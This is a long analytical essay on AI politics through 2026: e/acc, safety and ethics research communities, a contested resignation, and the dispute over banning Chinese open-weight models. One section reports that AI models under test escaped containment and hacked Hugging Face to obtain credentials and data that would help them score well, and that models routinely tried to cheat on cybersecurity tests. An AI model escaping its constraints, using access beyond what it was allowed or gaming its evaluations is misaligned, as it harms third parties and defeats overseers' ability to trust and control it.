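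*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper hostile to e/acc, lists the movement's main arguments: everything good comes from growth, free markets are the best way to run a technological society, human wants are infinite, and intelligence and energy use should drive each other upwards without limit. In their 2022 manifesto, the founders looked forward to "unthinkable next-generation lifeforms". In *The Automation Race*, a newspaper column from late 2023, Kevin Roose traced some of this to the British philosopher Nick Land, who had written that capitalism and AI would together outrun human control. Peter Park, an MIT researcher who ran a safety advocacy group, told Roose he considered e/acc "a dangerous unaccountable ideology".

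The founders were more moderate about alignment than their slogans. Jezos and another founder, "Bayeslord", repeatedly said they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare. Bayeslord called it "reliability engineering" and thought it valuable, though he also wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". They objected to people who wanted to slow development, whom they called "decels".

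Their followers' beliefs are harder to identify. Safety researchers who have tried to define e/acc complain that some supporters hope machines will surpass and replace us, while others say AI is ordinary software and no cause for worry. Some of these researchers suspect that the movement was always tiny and seemed larger because journalists wanted an opposing voice and its enemies kept talking about it.

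### The pause letter, the manifesto and the party

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Over a thousand people signed at first, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had released the open image model Stable Diffusion. So a leading supporter of open models could still call for a pause. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that AI posed a risk of extinction.

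Asparouhova thinks e/acc was mainly a reaction to technologists warning against their own work. In earlier disputes, technologists had defended their right to build and left the worrying to others. Open-source programmers resisted limits on how anyone could use their code, and cryptographers fought the export rules. Now many of the most prominent people in AI were asking for restrictions before their products had done any obvious damage, and the e/acc founders considered this timid.

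The musician Grimes joined one of the founders' public conversations that same March. She warned them that they were "freaking people out" and that frightened people would demand regulation. In November she was the DJ at their party.

Marc Andreessen, by then a rich patron of e/acc, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023 and named Jezos and Bayeslord among its "patron saints". He argued that technology is the main source of growth and that growth is the source of nearly everything else people want. Slowing AI would therefore cause preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder. Apart from the word "murder", this is a serious argument, because delay does harm people. But he assumes that AI will not itself cause a catastrophe, which is the point in dispute.

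Andreessen also described a long campaign against technology under names that included "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "sustainability". He thus grouped alignment research with the ethics camp, which often opposes it, and with internet companies' "trust and safety" departments, which remove abusive posts. He said his enemies were bad ideas rather than bad people, but a reader who knew "safety" only from chatbot refusals or deleted posts could now blame alignment research for both.

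His support made e/acc respectable among investors. Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator, endorsed it, and others added "e/acc" to their names on Twitter. People could associate themselves with e/acc without committing to very much. Sam Altman joked to Jezos that "you cannot out-accelerate me", although his company sold closed models and had asked the Senate for AI licensing that May.

The party, called "Keep AI Open", drew hundreds of people to a San Francisco nightclub a few hours after an OpenAI event for developers. According to Roose, a large banner read "Accelerate or Die", and another sign showed a diagram of a neural network with the words "Come and Take It". Texan settlers used that motto in 1835, when Mexican troops came to retrieve a cannon, and gun owners now use it against gun control. An open-source developer and a libertarian could both have agreed with the sign, even if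 they disagreed about the rest of the programme.

In December Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and now ran a chip start-up called Extropic. The name recalls the Extropians, whom Roose counts among the movement's predecessors. Forbes had described Verdon's goal as "unfettered, technology-crazed capitalism". Pirate Wires, a technology publication sympathetic to him, was furious and questioned whether anyone in the industry should speak to Forbes again. Roose saw no sign that the exposure had made Verdon's followers less enthusiastic.

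### Whether safety advocates helped create their opponents

In a 2024 exchange on LessWrong, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that safety advocates had helped turn e/acc into an organised political force. He accepted that it would have existed as a collection of anonymous Twitter accounts whatever they did. But he thought their hostility to open source was a large reason, and perhaps the largest, for the change, since people form a movement much more easily when they have an enemy. He feared that the result would be a Trump White House strongly opposed to regulating AI.

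Ngo mentioned the "Come and Take It" flags, which he saw as a direct response to proposals for governing AI. He also knew several libertarians who were too mature to be drawn to e/acc by its jokes but had moved towards it because they shared its opposition to SB 1047. He pointed out that Silicon Valley had resented the Democrats and the left-leaning press for a decade but had only recently organised against them. Silicon Valley might have directed its enthusiasm for innovation towards a politician such as Vivek Ramaswamy, who opposed regulation but had no strong views on AI.

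Another participant replied that the clash would have happened anyway. This participant argued that people in e/acc want the fastest possible progress and support open source as a means to it, while safety advocates generally do not believe that the fastest possible progress is good for the world. On this view, safety advocates could have avoided a fight only by never proposing a rule that slowed anyone down. If they had left open source alone, their first serious proposal about something else would have rallied the same opponents. When asked for more evidence, Ngo said that no "legible evidence" came to mind and that he was relying on his impressions as one of the few people with friends in both groups.

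Some individual accounts do resemble what Ngo described. One LessWrong commenter wrote that they had liked AI safety when it meant research on alignment and on understanding how models work, but lost sympathy when the movement seemed to turn against open source, competition and progress. The commenter worried about a future in which open models were illegal and OpenAI had no rivals. But open source was only one of the three complaints, and a single commenter cannot show which of them led other people to lose sympathy.

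A researcher could settle much of this with dated records showing when each prominent account adopted the e/acc label and what its owner had been writing about beforehand. If Ngo is right, many should have adopted it after proposals that threatened open models, and been discussing open models at the time. A surge after the pause letter, which was not aimed at open source, would favour the reply. Interviews with donors and organisers would also help, as would a comparison with a country where safety advocates never proposed limits on releasing weights.

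The available evidence is mixed. Verdon's first complaints were about working for big companies, and Asparouhova says many of the technologists who took up e/acc did not work on AI. She attributes their interest to years of public hostility to their industry. This supports the reply's account of how the movement began. But the movement's first big public event was a party for openness, which supports Ngo's view of what drew a crowd.

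Later political spending weakens Ngo's argument. The newsletter Obsolete reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that spends heavily against candidates who want to regulate AI. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs took part in early discussions about the committee. OpenAI makes most of its money from closed models, so Brockman would have had reason to dislike regulation even if no one had insulted open source. Andreessen Horowitz also kept objecting to SB 53 after legislators removed the parts that worried open-source developers. Ngo could answer that a movement can outlast its original grievance. His forecast about the White House largely came true, but the person who disagreed with him had expected much the same.

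Industry money and ordinary dislike of regulation would probably have produced an organised opposition anyway, but attacks on open source may well have given it allies among hobbyists and libertarians who would otherwise have stayed out.

### Five groups on Twitter

For a fellowship project, a software entrepreneur tried to map the camps using Twitter. He started with about 50 accounts that he considered good sources on AI, then used data on who followed whom to find other influential accounts. He had an AI model score how much each account wrote about AI, and left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. He collected up to 1,000 posts from each of the top 740 or so accounts, dating from March 2023 onwards, for a total of about 400,000. A model then summarised each person's views, and he grouped the summaries into five clusters.

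| Name given to the group | Outlook |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic Safety Establishment | AI could be catastrophic, but good engineering and institutions can manage the risk |
| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence kills everyone by default, so countries should agree to stop |
| Frontier Capability Maximizers | Larger models will lead to general intelligence, and developers can fix safety problems as they go |
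| Open Source Democratizers | Openness brings both safety and progress, and governments should regulate uses rather than the technology |
| Paradigm Skeptics | Current methods will not produce general intelligence, and present harms deserve more attention |

("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) The table has no e/acc group. Its supporters may be among those who want bigger models, the advocates of openness, or both. The first group trusts leading companies to build general intelligence, while the second fears what will happen if only a few companies have it. The advocates of openness also say they care about safety, as Jeremy Howard does, so "open source against safety" is a poor description of their position.

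The method has serious limits. The clusters are based on AI-written summaries, which tend to turn a person's scattered and inconsistent posts into a tidy worldview. A clustering program will also produce groups whether or not the people in them feel they have anything in common. One man chose the starting accounts, and the limit on followers excludes Andreessen and Musk. The results are a reasonable sketch of the range of opinions but not of how many people hold them. The posts are dated, though, so somebody could use the same collection to test Ngo's claim.

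### Left, right and a missing survey

In 2020 the research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* warned that arguments about existential risk from AI could become tied to political ideologies, as beliefs about climate change had in the United States. It said the quality of the discussion might then suffer.

The accelerationists said they had moved past left-right politics. Verdon thought a culture war between acceleration and decline had replaced the old one between left and right. The historian Fred Turner, quoted in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), describes Silicon Valley accelerationism as part of a movement whose members think they can do without left and right "if we just get technology right". In an informal Twitter poll that Asparouhova cites, people in e/acc split about evenly between left and right.

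That poll is poor evidence, because anyone who saw it could answer and it included no technologists outside the movement for comparison. There seems to be no good survey of how technologists' views on AI safety vary with their politics. People who argue about these camps often assume that libertarian or conservative engineers distrust alignment research more than their colleagues do, which may be true but hasn't been shown.

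Research on the general public is a weak substitute. A companion to the Twitter project compared posts about AI on Bluesky, where many users lean left, and Truth Social, where most lean right. A model extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts on each site. The write-up reported that 64% of the Bluesky claims were very negative about AI, against 15% on Truth Social. A reader pointed out that the chart instead seemed to show that most Bluesky claims were only somewhat negative and that very negative claims were more common on Truth Social. One of the project's authors agreed that this was worth pointing out and called the work exploratory and fairly low-effort. He was more confident that Bluesky users had hardly anything good to say about AI.

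### The divide between safety and ethics researchers

Among researchers, the best-measured division is between people who study safety and people who study ethics, two groups that Andreessen's manifesto put on the same side. In *Mind the Gap!* (2026), Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labeled a paper "safety" if it matched only safety keywords, "ethics" if it matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both. They classified each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

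Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. The figure would have been about 50% if co-authors had paired up without regard to field, so the two groups work mostly apart.

The headline figure probably exaggerates the gap, however. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with their own kind. Write SS for the number of links between two safety authors, EE for links between two ethics authors, and SE for links between one of each:

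SS ÷ (SS + SE) = 0.735, so SS ≈ 2.77 × SE

EE ÷ (EE + SE) = 0.682, so EE ≈ 2.14 × SE

(SS + EE) ÷ (SS + EE + SE) ≈ 4.92 ÷ 5.92 ≈ 83.1%

The three percentages are exactly consistent if the network contains only these two kinds of author. But 51% of the authors with two or more papers were mixed, meaning they had published something that touched on both subjects, if only by matching a keyword. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these people out or assigned each of them to a side, and they do not say which.

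The study also reports that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people. To check whether this was specific to safety and ethics, Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the authors' labels and measured again.

| Measure | Actual network | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
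| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows barely change, so the dependence on a few prolific authors is mostly a feature of AI research in general. The last row is better evidence of a divide, though the divide is moderate. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that people can read and use each other's work without coauthoring papers. They also studied conference papers, which leaves out preprints and the forum posts where safety researchers do much of their arguing.

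Nobody seems to have done a similar study of people who publish open models. It would be more informative about the present dispute, since alignment researchers often need open weights for their experiments and may collaborate with open developers more than one would guess from the arguments on Twitter.

### The safety field seen by sociologists

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the culture of the AI safety field by observing its forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions and reading its papers. They called it an "epistemic community", meaning a group whose members share beliefs about what matters and what counts as good evidence. Their article appeared in a 2024 issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. The issue's editors complain in a podcast about it, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists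 limit what mainstream computer science can publish.

Ahmed and colleagues describe how the field reproduces itself. Career advisers direct able students towards work on catastrophic risk, and the students learn the vocabulary on forums. Forecasters assign dates and probabilities to distant dangers, and sponsors offer prizes for work on the questions they think important. Someone can go through all of this and meet few people who doubt the basic premise. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws three worries from the study: the field relies heavily on trust and reputation, it risks becoming a monoculture, and a fairly small group has a large influence on policy. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds that the same funders often support different parts of the field.

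Open-source critics make very similar complaints, as 1a3orn did about the research on biological weapons. The sociologists confirm that the network exists, but its members may or may not be right about AI. Most sciences rely on reputation, and a small field with few donors will have overlapping funders even if everyone in it is honest. The insularity was also partly a choice, though academic journals would probably not have welcomed the subject in 2005. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes that people worried about existential risk escaped some of the burdens of academia by building their own institutions, and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

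Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make the harsher charge that the safety field descends from a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics, including transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions). Their argument applies to more than the safety field, because the Extropians are also ancestors of the crypto world, and Verdon named his company in their style. An idea's ancestry may be a good reason to examine it closely, but it can't show that the idea is false.

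Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study neighbouring communities in depth, so their work gives no reason to think the safety field is more insular than its rivals. The e/acc founders also met in a small online circle, developed a private vocabulary and found wealthy patrons. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that safety research has broadened in response to such criticism, and lists four ways in which safety and ethics researchers deal with each other, ranging from open confrontation to deliberate bridge-building.

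### The "psyop" accusation of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic researcher resigns*. The post had 173 million views by late September. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade.

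Several people called the affair a "psyop" (psychological operation), by which they meant a dishonest campaign to create alarm. The best known was Elon Musk, who owned a competitor of both companies. He wrote that someone had been preparing "the groundwork for this psy op (for lack of a better term)" for a long time. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023 and supported SB 1047 in 2024, so he had not always opposed AI safety.

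Musk was replying to the researcher Parker Thayer, whose evidence *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) sets out. Thayer found that accounts of people worried about extinction had spread Coxon's post within minutes, when attention has the most effect on the site's algorithm. He said that these people and the AI companies belonged to overlapping funding networks. Two of the main donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had invested in Anthropic. Thayer also thought it suspicious that the resignation came so close to a radical bill on AI and that so many Democrats took it up.

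This shows that people who agreed with Coxon helped spread his post quickly, perhaps by arrangement, but not that any of them was pretending. The donors' role was also public. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported that wealthy supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading institutions to take existential risk seriously. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left Anthropic two months before he was due to receive any of his shares. This counts strongly against the idea that he was advertising the company, but less against his being part of a political campaign, since campaigners also make sacrifices.

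Ben Goertzel, who has worked on general AI and decentralised networks for decades, made that milder accusation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He accepted that Coxon's fears were heartfelt but objected to the story that Coxon was a programmer suddenly alarmed by his own work. Coxon had been a fellow at a London college of political technology in 2021, and the following year he reportedly received a scholarship of about $20,000 from Moskovitz's foundation. Goertzel admitted that the exact amount was "online gossip at this point". If this outline is right, it corrects the popular version of events, but a scholarship in 2022 is far from proof of an organised media operation in 2026.

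Three days after the resignation, Robby Soave rejected the accusation in the libertarian magazine Reason, under the headline "AI Doom Is Misguided, Not a Psyop". He thought the accusation's supporters ignored simpler reasons why reporters and politicians would take up such a story, and he urged people on the pro-AI side to avoid paranoia and bad faith. He said the warnings could still be a marketing stunt by the companies, and he asked how Hubinger had arrived at 10% and whether the figure allowed for lives that superintelligence might save. He argued that anyone who believes such a number should describe the threat more precisely. That is a fair demand, and it doesn't imply that Hubinger was lying.

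Safety advocates soon made the same accusation against their critics. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a cult or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more frequent after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or industry-funded political groups, although some had no known ties to any of them. Johnston, who runs a watchdog that criticises the AI industry, acknowledged that the safety groups are also well funded.

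His analysis has much the same weakness as Thayer's. He searched for posts that made these attacks, so he was bound to find many of them. People also comment more on any subject when it is in the news. Those who share an employer or donor may say similar things because they agree.

The evidence of actual deception concerns earlier events. In May the journalist Taylor Lorenz revealed that marketing agencies were offering influencers $5,000 a video to spread messages for Build American AI, a sister organisation of Leading the Future. Johnston had already caught a contractor working for the group using AI-generated "journalists" to attack critics of the industry. Leading the Future said it had not known and that the contract was over. Lorenz and Johnston later linked Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posed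 as a safety activist and used violent language. One of its posts showed an assault rifle in response to a warning about AI, and another compared Sam Altman to a caterpillar that "murders insects", as Obsolete recounts.

Nobody has produced anything comparable about Coxon's post. Obsolete argues that no fake campaign could have won it 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a better reputation. The argument has some force, but the post could have had a coordinated start and still drawn a genuine response.

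That month the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump described fears of AI taking over the world as "a HOAX". Most of the members of Congress who called for action after the resignation were Democrats. This is close to what *ARCHES* warned of in 2020, though the parties have not fully separated. As recently as April, a safety campaigner told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders were on the same side.

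## The 2026 dispute over restricting Chinese open-weight models

In 2026, some officials in Washington wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, which by then included most of the best downloadable models. Less than two months before Coxon resigned, crypto firms and open-source developers opposed restrictions alongside Microsoft and Google. The opponents prevailed, at least for that year, partly by arguing that openness makes AI safer.

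### Kimi K3 and talk of a ban

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. It scored near the top of industry tests at a far lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot considered it as good as the best American models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that British and American government testers found it significantly weaker than other frontier models at hacking. An interview by Froman in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* indicates that Moonshot posted the weights later, apparently on 27 July. Much of the argument therefore happened before outsiders could download the model.

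On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and had drafted rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. The White House had considered letting American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that these plans would stifle innovation stopped them all, but some of those officials had since left.

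David Sacks wrote on X that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months these laboratories "or their allies" had proposed a ban on open models. This serious allegation comes from one anonymous person, and "allies" could mean almost anyone who worries about AI. Two days later, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights, but quoted neither asking for a ban.

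It is hard to tell how close the government came to restricting the models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites New York Times sources who said that senior officials had discussed sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation" and denied any serious discussion of a blanket ban. Both accounts could be true, because a rule for cloud companies would have fallen short of a blanket ban, though it could still have kept most businesses from using the largest models.

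The new Little Tech Association, a group of nearly 200 start-ups and small companies including Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, appealed to President Trump, Howard Lutnick and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* quotes the founder Suhail Doshi, who predicted "hundreds of companies that instantly die" and said the rest would have to spend their money on Anthropic. The association accepted that the government might have real security concerns and asked it to use "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer".

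### The letter of 24 July

That Friday, 25 companies and organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia shared it in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views. The letter defends open weights in general and does not mention China, Moonshot or foreign models, so a company could sign it without defending anything Moonshot had done.

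Much of the case for open weights in the original text, which Microsoft and Nvidia both signed, is commercial. Open weights let a business use a small, cheap model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for the hardest problems. They create competition among developers and among companies that sell chips and hosting. A customer who holds the weights can adapt a model to private data and keep the result if a supplier raises its prices. Members of r/LocalLLaMA had given similar reasons for running models at home.

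The signers admit that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. This is a reasonable answer to people who think only about attackers, but it does not address irreversibility. Like any estimate of marginal risk, it also depends on how much the models help attackers compared with defenders.

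They also suggest that openness may be among the most important paths to safety. In their view, closed models are not safe by default, because thieves can steal them, users can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Relying on a few closed models also leaves society with a few points of failure. Many people can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards, as programmers have done with open-source software.

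The point about research is sound, since many alignment experiments require the weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem" for researchers like him. The comparison with software is weaker, because a programmer can find and correct a fault by reading the code, but nobody can find one by reading trillions of weights. Fixes to models also spread less reliably, because most people who run old software want the security update, while someone who uses a model to write malware has a reason to keep the copy without safeguards.

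### The break-in at Hugging Face

The signers had a recent example of a closed model failing, but did not mention it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that two models, one of them unreleased, had escaped their constraints the week before while trying to steal information that would help them score well on a test. The models accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Notes by Lex's *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident* (2026), but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models on its site.

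The Hugging Face breach challenged the assumption that keeping weights private keeps the public safe. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open models, while OpenAI was testing them. No outsider had stolen or misused them. The filters on closed models then hindered Hugging Face's own investigation, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, concluded in a statement quoted by Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety.

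However, the break-in does not show that publishing the weights would have been safer. OpenAI could stop running its models, and nobody else had a copy. If it had already released the weights, everyone who downloaded them would have had a model with the same tendency to hack its way to a better score. That tendency is an alignment failure, and it is not limited to closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute said that every model it had ever tested had tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

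The incident is better evidence for outside scrutiny of closed laboratories than for open release. A week after the disclosure, Forlini noted growing calls for OpenAI to reveal more about what had happened. An outside inspector with a right to see the records would meet those calls without OpenAI having to publish its weights, and so might a law requiring companies to report such incidents.

### From 25 signers to 273

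OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies with the most to lose from cheap open models, were missing from the original list. OpenAI and Google added their names the following weekend. By 28 July the letter had more than 50 corporate supporters, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026). The version on Microsoft's website in August had 273 names. The table groups some of them by main business, although several fit more than one group.

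| Kind of signer | Examples | Likely benefit from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Groq, SambaNova | More customers who need their own chips |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Together AI | Fees for running other developers' models |
| Model developers | Meta, Mistral, Google, OpenAI | Freedom to publish models of their own |
| Businesses that use models | DoorDash, Uber, Spotify, Replit | Lower prices and more suppliers |
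| Security companies | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler | Models that do not block defensive work |
| Crypto-related firms | Coinbase, Block, Venice, Nous Research, Prime Intellect | Independence from a few closed suppliers |
| Open-source bodies | Linux Foundation, Mozilla, WordPress.org | A larger shared stock of technology |
| Safety-related groups | EleutherAI, Goodfire | Weights to study |

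More than 20 of the signers rent out computers or run models for other companies. The five crypto-related firms make up less than 2% of the list, so the coalition was mainly businesses that sell or use computing. The safety-related signers do technical research. Goodfire, for example, studies what happens inside models, which is difficult or impossible without the weights. Organisations that warn of catastrophe or test for it, such as the Center for AI Safety and METR, are not on the list.

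The Open Source Initiative is also missing from the list, though an absence may mean only that nobody asked. It made much the same case separately in *Openness Made All of This Possible*, arguing that restrictions would hide Chinese models from American security researchers while "leaving them available to everyone else".

OpenAI's signature is the hardest to interpret, because Axios had reported only days earlier that the company was warning Washington about open weights. An OpenAI spokesperson had said that progress in Chinese models showed the need for a national framework to test new models but was not an argument against openness. That position is compatible with the letter, which objects only to "premature" and "sweeping" restrictions, so signing it committed OpenAI to very little.

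Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). It was less isolated on safety in general, and on 28 July it joined more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other competitors in asking the government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI.

### Amodei's position and Masnick's rejoinder

Dario Amodei answered his critics on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". Above all, he feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to the army and the secret police.

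He also worried that people would use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, and that the models might have serious alignment problems. He thought open weights from any country could make this danger worse, because nobody can monitor or recall them. But he argued that a ban on their use by American businesses would not help, since an attacker is unlikely to be a legitimate American business. The ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal.

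He proposed three other measures:

- The United States would stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and would act against smuggling.
- It would deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
- Developers would have to submit every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to safety tests before release. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

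Amodei acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. He thought this might be possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

He agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access, competition and customers' control. But he disputed that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. His example was biological weapons, where defence takes years. The example is a good one, but he was rejecting a stronger claim than the signers had made, since they wrote that openness "may" be a path to safety. He wanted tests to settle the matter rather than assumptions on either side.

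Two days later Mike Masnick (2026) argued in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company nonetheless wanted to ban everything that made such models good. Masnick runs Techdirt, a technology blog that has long defended free speech online. He compared open-weight models to Linux and predicted that the most widely used one would become the foundation for a generation of software. If American developers could not use the Chinese models, he argued, the wider open ecosystem would develop around foreign tools without them.

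Masnick's charge is partly fair. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so cutting off their access to chips and to American models' answers would make open models worse overall. But neither measure would stop Meta or Nvidia from publishing weights. Masnick also weakened his case by arguing that distilled models are likely to be less powerful than the originals and to lag behind them. If distillation adds so little, policing it would not remove everything that makes open models good.

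Developers of open models have more reason to worry about the tests than developers of closed ones. A company whose closed model fails can add a filter on its servers and try again, but users of an open model can leave the filter out, so its developer would have to remove the dangerous ability from the weights. Amodei mentioned recent research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open models safer. If such methods don't work, a rule that treats open and closed models alike could still keep the most capable open ones off the market. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the danger is real, which the tests are supposed to establish.

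### Whether distillation is theft

In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a strong model and trains a weaker one to give similar answers. The small open models of 2023 were trained this way on ChatGPT's answers, and companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. Nobody in the July dispute objected to distillation itself.

Anthropic objected to how some Chinese companies had obtained the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reports the company's allegation that Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts for 29 million exchanges with Claude. Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model and of training K3 on Nvidia servers that the United States had barred from sale to China. He called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial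 distillation". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called it theft and threatened sanctions.

Masnick considered it nonsense to call distillation "theft". He described it as learning from another model's results, much as a person learns by reading. He also pointed out that Anthropic had trained on whatever text it could get, and had paid a large settlement to authors over a library of pirated books. This weakens Anthropic's standing to complain, but the company it accuses may have behaved badly too. A libertarian who rejects intellectual property altogether may still object to opening thousands of accounts under false names and breaking the terms of service.

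Masnick also doubted that Moonshot had enough time to copy Fable 5. According to Anthropic's announcement, the model came out on 9 June. The government then forced it offline for nearly three weeks, so it was available for only about 17 days before K3 appeared. A campaign as large as the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would have fitted into those 17 days if each of the 25,000 accounts had sent about 68 requests a day, which a program could easily do. But Moonshot would also have needed time to train on the answers. The timing makes the accusation doubtful but doesn't rule it out. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's.

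The US government broadened its accusation on 8 September, when three American security agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Advocates of open models told Axios they feared that treating distillation as theft would lead to restrictions even on independently developed models. The fear is reasonable, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a model learned something through distillation.

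The letter's signers and Amodei were closer on unlawful copying than their public quarrel implied. Both wanted the government to address it through targeted measures. Anthropic also took technical steps of its own. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October the company stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, a trick that had helped them extract the model's reasoning.

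### What each side stood to gain

Forlini did not believe anyone's principled reasons. Nvidia profits when more companies run their own models, and it needs new customers because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on its chips. Replit builds products on other companies' models and wants them cheap, and its president openly welcomed the "price pressure" from China. Forlini thought that OpenAI, which had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, might fear government control over which models companies can offer. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

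Anthropic's interests are just as clear. A ban would have removed cheap competitors, and limits on chips and distillation would hold them back more gradually. Amodei's refusal to support a ban is some evidence that he was sincere, but he published it after the outcry had begun, when supporting a ban would have badly hurt his standing with developers. OpenAI was also late in signing the letter. Neither statement shows what the companies' lobbyists had asked for in private before July.

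Huang and Amodei disagreed most directly over chips, since Nvidia makes them and Anthropic wants fewer sold to China. The letter does not mention limits on chip sales. By early December Huang was testifying to Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a critical commentary, put the value of restricted Nvidia chips that had reached China at $10 billion.

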